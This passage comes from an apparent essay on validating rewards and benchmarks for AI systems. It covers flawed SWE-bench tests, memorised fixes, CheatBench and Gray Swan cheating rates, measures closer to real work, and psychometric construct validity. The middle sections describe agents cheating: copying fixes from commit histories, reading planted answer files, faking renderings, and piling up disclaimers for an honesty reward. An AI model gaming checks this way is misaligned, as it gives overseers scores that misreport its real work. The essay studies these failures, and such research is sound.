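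The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without doing what the issue asked. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which the benchmark would hardly measure. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and today's models are much stronger. METR also found that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but it calls this evidence weak. Among models that led the field when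 they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

### Strict tests and thin tests

A few weeks before METR's study, OpenAI reported the opposite fault, that some tests reject good code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found that 59.4 percent of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

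In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered work that the issue didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one, so models that fixed only that one failed.

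METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. The choice of samples probably explains most of the difference from OpenAI's findings. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests are concentrated. METR looked mostly at patches that had passed, the only place a reviewer can find tests that check too little.

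The flawed tasks that OpenAI found make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. A few flawed tasks hardly matter when a model solves only a third of the benchmark, but by early 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent. An agent that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, so the benchmark could measure very little further improvement.

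An agent can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the issue, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an option called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added such an option around version 4.1.

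Contamination inflated mathematics scores too, but a capable model can work out the answer to a mathematics question. Even a very skilled model can't deduce an arbitrary name used in a hidden test, so stricter tests give a greater advantage to models that have already seen the fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes SWE-bench Pro as a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation.

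In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher then decided that 200 (27.4 percent of the benchmark) were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1 percent) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30 percent. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. This time the reviewers also found tests that an incomplete fix could pass. That was the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark according to the agents' review, and in 9.4 percent according to the engineers.

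By the engineers' count, only 65.9 percent of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have gotten at least 14 points from broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain about nine of those points. For the other five, the model must have met a requirement that the task description omitted or misstated, either by guessing well or by having memorized the original fix.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

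### Agents that look for the answer

An agent that copies a fix from the repository's history raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. If the training tasks also have the fix in their history, agents that look for it get more reward during training, and the same habit then raises their benchmark scores as if it were skill.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cheat when they get the chance. Its tasks fall into ten categories. The agent should clearly do each task by itself, but most tasks include a planted clue to an answer. In one, the agent must work out from a photograph where it was taken, and the photograph's metadata names a file with the coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. In the software engineering tasks, the agent has to fix an issue, and it cheats if it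 searches the project's history for the existing fix.

| Agent | Cheating rate, average of all ten categories | Software engineering only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of the nine agents tested and Grok 4.7 the highest. But an agent's overall rate doesn't predict its behavior on coding tasks well. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the fix, yet it cheated in every creative writing task. Developers may have trained their models not to look for fixes in coding, where benchmark makers had already complained about it. Some models may also never have learned to do it, since the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't look for the fix either.

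These rates come from tests that gave agents opportunities to cheat, and they depend heavily on the set-up. One agent, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated in 41.6 percent of cases on average when it ran in its developer's own software and in 96.6 percent in a general-purpose program for agents. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities planted in the tests.

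In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results from its own 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in both sets of tests, so its advantage over them is probably real. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra come from different tests, so they can't measure how much OpenAI's newer model has improved.

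Training seems to account for part of these differences. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute concluded from its cybersecurity tests that training methods, as well as capability, strongly affect how much a model cheats. Rewarding honesty can also produce unwanted behavior. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid a training run in which agents had learned to pile up disclaimers because an honesty reward gave them credit for it.

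### Measures closer to the work

Faulty tests and cheating make it hard to tell how much of a rise in a test score is real. Measures that depend less on unit tests, or don't use them at all, show that much of the improvement is real.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index first appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that a year later the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded on around a fifth of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

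A rise from one project in 40 to two in five is strong evidence that agents have become more useful, because a finished project has to satisfy a person who looks at it. But agents can still cheat. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that the team first noticed agents taking shortcuts on this index. For instance, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. An evaluator who tries to rotate the object will notice, but one who only glances at the picture may not.

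METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can handle. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

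The pace at which time horizons are growing is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under all the assumptions it tested. But people differ a great deal in how long they take to do the same task. A systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

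The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is still based on the kind of score that developers can train on. METR therefore added tasks that need judgement, and agents did worse on them. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

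OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures agents on the everyday work of the company's researchers, which nobody designed for automatic grading. It estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Those success rates are below half on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Naam is right that a benchmark designed for automatic grading tends to select tidy tasks. A researcher's real task may depend on an old decision that nobody wrote down, and an agent can fail because it lacks that information. But success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. As with Texas's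 test scores, the independent measure confirms a good part of the rise, although the convenient one overstates the level.

Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded in 69 percent of communication tasks, and that seemingly finished work could need substantial correction. So agents did worse at some programming than at communication, even though they could be trained on programming with automatic rewards. Production code has to fit into a large system and keep working there, and a few unit tests don't check much of that.

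### When the better yardstick becomes a target

SWE-bench was closer to real work than earlier benchmarks because it used bugs from real projects, while they had mostly used short exercises. Within three years of its release, OpenAI had abandoned the improved version. The same could happen to the Remote Labor Index. A developer could buy thousands of finished freelance projects, train a reward model to imitate the evaluators, and train agents against that model.

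I expect the agents would get better at freelance work, because an evaluator's opinion of a finished project reflects more of what a client wants than unit tests do. But any faked rendering that got past both the reward model and the index's evaluators would also raise the score, so a ten-point gain would mean less than it does now.

A reward based on maintainers' decisions would have similar effects. Unlike unit tests, it would encourage agents to write readable code, but it would also encourage code that merely looks correct to a busy reviewer. Unit tests that the developer had kept out of training would then be a valuable check on the maintainers' decisions, because tidy formatting doesn't help incorrect code pass them.

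OpenAI recommends benchmarks written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers, such as its own GDPval, a collection of professional tasks. Keeping tasks private stops models from memorising them, but a developer can still train on similar tasks graded by similar reviewers.

METR notes that open-source projects could also change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers use language models for most of the reviewing, a project's decision to accept code becomes another score from an AI judge. An outcome that takes a year to appear, such as whether the project has had to remove the agent's code, would be much harder to train on.

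## Can a reward framing be tested from outside?

So many measures have turned out to be faulty that a sceptic might conclude no reward can be validated. The sceptic would argue that every measure is a proxy for the goal, and that people can check a proxy only against another measure. That measure is also a proxy and needs its own check, so the checking never ends. If this is right, a developer gains little by paying for an independent evaluation, since it only adds another unproven score.

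### The regress argument

The first premise has exceptions. Winning is the goal in Go, and a proof that Lean accepts does prove the statement in the code. But most of the systems people care about fit the premise. For example, nobody has a direct measure of good advice or a good evening's viewing.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a test can be examined without a second score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a classic paper on the theory of testing, lists several ways to do this. One is to watch people take the test. If students lose marks in mathematics because they misread the questions, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. Another is to analyse the scoring rule. Some tests of "empathy" asked people to predict how a stranger would fill in a questionnaire, and a mathematical argument showed that the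 scores mixed several attributes of the person guessing. Watching the boat in CoastRunners is a check of the first kind, and counting how few rubric items penalise errors is a check of the second. A sceptic can call these observations measures too, but both can expose a fault without a perfect standard to compare against.

Even if both premises held, the conclusion would not follow. Cronbach and Meehl knew this regress, because psychologists of their time usually validated a test against a "criterion", such as a psychiatrist's rating, that might be no better than the test. Trying to tie every criterion to a more ultimate one leads to "infinite frustration". They instead let imperfect measures support one another, as happened with temperature. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a mercury column agreed roughly with touch, but different observers also read it alike, samples of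 the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the readings had an almost linear relation to the pressure of a gas. A theory of moving molecules later explained these regularities. People now trust the thermometer over the hand, although they first took it seriously because it agreed with the hand.

Construct validity, the idea the paper made famous, concerns qualities such as anxiety that no single criterion defines. A researcher states what the quality should and shouldn't correlate with, then checks these predictions. The result is a degree of validity, which the researcher can sometimes put bounds on. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates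 at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, at least 36 percent probably reflects creativity. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36 and 84 percent. The lower bound is less certain, because the test and the puzzle might share something irrelevant, just as two AI judges might both give confident prose high scores.

Training on a reward changes the outputs that the reward scores, whereas reading a thermometer doesn't change the weather. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a close parallel to reward training, coaching pupils for a test. The test is a valid measure of intellectual ability if the coaching also improves a pupil's intellectual work at school, and a poor one if it improves only test-taking. They were making the carry-over claim two decades before Goodhart wrote about monetary policy.

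### Several qualities, several methods

Two measures can agree because they measure the same quality or because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes separating the two by measuring several qualities, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Different methods should agree about the same quality (convergent validity), and measures of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity).

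One example is a 1934 study of schoolchildren that measured traits both through ratings by fellow pupils and through a word-association test.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Courtesy and honesty, both from pupils' ratings | 0.74 |
| Courtesy and honesty, both from the word test | 0.27 |
| Courtesy from ratings, courtesy from the word test | 0.13 |
| Honesty from ratings, honesty from the word test | 0.12 |

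Someone with only the ratings would have concluded that courteous children are honest. More likely, pupils gave high marks for everything to the children they liked. (The word test was also unreliable, which lowers every correlation that involves it.)

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, so two methods that share some error can still be informative. If the shared error raises all the correlations between the methods, the correlations between measures of the same quality should still be higher than the rest. Suppose two AI judges each grade answers for accuracy and style. If the first judge's accuracy grades agree as closely with the second's style grades as with the second's accuracy grades, there is no evidence that either judge can tell accuracy from style.

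*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks, arguing that a set of benchmarks is a more trustworthy measure of an ability if their scores both converge and discriminate. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how far existing benchmarks do this by comparing the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One analysis examined what predicted similar rankings among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). Grading by an AI judge was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 0.53, while claiming to measure the same thing did not help predict similarity (−0.06). When they also distinguished multiple-choice questions from exact-match answers, format still mattered about twice as much as subject. The two effects are hard to separate fully because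 the benchmarks don't cover every combination of subject and format. Even so, a developer who sees a gain on one AI-judged benchmark and confirms it on another may largely be repeating the first test.

Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a test of social bias that many companies report, seems to measure the wrong thing. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A company that improved its model's reasoning could therefore report progress on bias without having reduced it.

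Tests of over-refusal, by contrast, worked as intended. A model can score well on refusal by turning down almost everything, so researchers built separate tests that penalise refusing harmless requests. Models that rank high on one kind of test usually rank low on the other, so a developer who rewards refusal and reports both scores will notice if the model has become useless.

AI judges need the same treatment as benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a test of agreement with preferences but 19th on a test of spotting correct answers. Only two judges ranked in the top three on all three of the paper's tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main criterion because AI judges may share biases, and it bars its AI judges from rating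 models by their own maker.

All this can show that a score measures accuracy, for example, but not that people want accuracy. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two researchers who disagree about whether "aggressiveness" includes repressed hostility. The same evidence will convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. They conclude that whoever proposes a test must state the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who proposes a reward framing. When YouTube's experimenters found that people viewed more videos but didn't spend more time watching, they interpreted this as greater enjoyment. If they had stated beforehand what greater enjoyment should change, such as survey ratings, the result could have counted against that interpretation.

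### The reward hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning sometimes defend reward maximisation in much more general terms. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) makes the related proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence. Not everyone in the field is comfortable with this, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of its three dogmas.

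Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of events, and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
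3. Independence: replacing part of each option with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same first step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. With the fifth, the value u of a history satisfies

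u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first step, h is everything after it, r is the reward and γ is the factor in the fifth condition.

A diner who wants fish once a day breaks the fifth condition. The diner prefers fish for dinner after a meat lunch and meat after a fish lunch, so changing the lunch reverses the preference. A reward can express this if, and only if, it takes lunch into account. Bowling and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the designer, who may have more information than the program, calculate the reward.

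For goals that meet the conditions, the hypothesis is a theorem, but it doesn't support any particular reward. There may well be some reward that ranks YouTube's possible recommenders exactly as a thoughtful viewer would, and watch time may still be a bad one. Bowling and colleagues also derive the reward from complete preferences, whereas a developer starts with a reward and has only scattered evidence of the preferences.

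How much evidence would be enough? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that a true reward r\* exists and that the program maximises an approximation r̂. If the designer conveys k bits of information about r\*, then

k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

where I is the mutual information, roughly how much r̂ reveals about r\*. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable program that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. The proof assumes a program that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, which is an idealisation. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the program's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results, much as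 stopping early did in the over-optimisation experiments.

### Goals that one number cannot express

Some goals break the five conditions. The usual kind of reward is a single number that depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks, though an efficient algorithm can tell which tasks these are. Skalse and Abate (2024) identify three broad classes of such tasks in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

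The first involves several objectives at once. They prove that if a single reward can replace several, a weighted sum of those rewards will also work. For example, the average satisfaction of two groups of users with three recommenders might be as follows.

| Recommender | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

An operator who cares most about the worse-served group ranks C first, but no weighted sum produces that ranking. With equal weights, A and B each score 5 and C scores 4, and any other weights raise the score of either A or B.

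The second class involves risk. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how many points one already has, but the usual kind of reward does not depend on that total. The third class concerns what a program could do, such as an instruction that it should always be able to return to where it started. A designer who knows the environment can list the places it couldn't return from and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment, and people use reinforcement learning largely because they don't know the environment in advance.

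These results matter less for a chatbot that receives one score for a finished answer, because the developer can calculate that score by any formula, including the all-or-nothing groups that some researchers use in rubrics. The limits apply to averages over many users and to long sequences of actions. Skalse and Abate also use a strict standard, under which the reward must rank every policy correctly and not just the best one, and they point to specialised algorithms that can handle many of the tasks the usual reward can't express.

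Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the preferences themselves as a target. They argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from reasons and values, that it changes with time and context, and that some values have no common scale. Someone torn between justice and mercy may have no preference between them, which is different from finding them equally good and violates completeness. Behaviour alone doesn't settle what people prefer either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out the absurd theory that people are trying to get what they don't want. (People's preferences can also be inconsistent, as the users of addictive apps show.)

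"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. An assistant that flatters a user about a bad business plan fails in its role even if the user enjoys the flattery. A published standard makes the framing claim easier to argue about because outsiders can examine it, unlike somebody's private preferences. But someone still has to judge whether the system meets the standard, and OpenAI's launch checks failed to do this for sycophancy.

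### When the metric is the goal

A company can avoid the regress by saying that the metric is its goal. If it wants revenue for its own sake, an A/B test that shows higher revenue is as conclusive as a win in Go, and outsiders can't tell the company that it has misunderstood what it wants.

This defence is sound, but it covers less than it seems to, even for the company, because a test can only measure revenue earned so far. A month's revenue is a proxy for revenue over the next ten years, and a poor one for Google's search ads. Retention is an even less direct measure, since a company usually wants people to stay because they bring in money.

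A viewer who learns that a recommender met the company's target still knows very little about whether it improves their evenings. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that someone who rejects the theory behind a test "must validate the test for himself". On a social platform, that requires experiments with hundreds or thousands of people, like those on Twitter and Facebook. A single user can't run one, so users depend on platforms giving researchers enough access to do it for them.

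Companies also rarely rely on this defence in public. Zuckerberg promised that time on Facebook would become more valuable, and Goodrow testified that YouTube aims to give people value. These are framing claims about the users' goal, so revenue and retention can't establish them, however well those measures serve the company's goal.

### Keeping the yardstick separate

Gehrmann wants research on reward models and on evaluation metrics to share methods without merging. One argument for sharing is a small experiment on difficult translation pairs meant for testing reward models. A three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, though it did worse on translations into English. Gehrmann argues against merging because of Goodhart's law and the risk that a few benchmarks would determine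 what everyone optimises.

Another of Gehrmann's experiments shows how hard it is to share methods without also sharing errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether the source article supported a summary. They agreed with each other 89 percent of the time, but none of the prompted models in the test matched the human labels more than about 74 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two judges of that accuracy with unrelated errors would agree only about 60 percent of the time. Mistakes in the human labels would explain some of the difference, since two correct judges would then both seem to be wrong. The rest is presumably shared error. If researchers build rewards and metrics from the same models and data, the scores will not be independent, even if the two fields are nominally separate.

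Developers can also check whether the proxy and the outcome still agree after training, a test similar to the one Prentice set for surrogate endpoints in medicine. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) automated this check for games and simulations. One of their six detectors tracks the correlation between the proxy reward and the true objective, and raises an alarm when it falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78 percent of the system's alarms were correct, and it caught 82 percent of the reward hacking. For the other 13,091 episodes, the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and don't use those episodes to measure accuracy.

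The method requires a measure of the true objective throughout training, which is available in a simulator but not for a chatbot. A chatbot's developer would have to pay experts to assess a sample of answers at intervals. Correlation can also miss a uniform shift. If a policy learns to open every answer with a compliment that earns two extra points, the best answers still score highest and the correlation stays the same, but the average score rises by two points even though the answers are no better. The developer therefore has to compare the averages as well.

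The most common safeguard is a held-out evaluation, one that the developer says it hasn't used for training. Outsiders mostly have to take this on trust, although details such as OpenAI's note on which tests it built after training GPT-6 Astra make the claim more useful. Even if the claim is true, a team that trains 16 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score has used that score to choose the product. Errors that happened to favor that version then inflate its score, as in the earlier example of picking the best of 16 answers.

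This happens slowly, and Marklund and colleagues' way of counting information helps to explain why. Choosing one of 16 versions uses at most four bits from the held-out score, because four yes-or-no answers can identify the choice. A team that makes such a choice every week uses about 200 bits a year, far fewer than the 100,000 that a large set of comparisons can supply in training. But a few bits can do a lot of damage if the versions differ in one important respect. OpenAI had only a handful of finalists when the A/B test favoured HH, the flattering version. Fresh questions remove the effect of luck on the old ones, but a grader's bias towards flattery remains.

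A developer can keep its measures reliable for longer by using different ones for different purposes and using the best one rarely. Goel and colleagues did this in their research-planning experiment, using one model for the reward, another to choose when to stop training, and human experts for the final comparison. The experts' judgments remained independent, but the second model's scores were no longer fully independent once the team had used them to choose the stopping point. If the team had trained twenty more versions and published the one those experts liked best, it would have needed a new panel to find out how good that version was.
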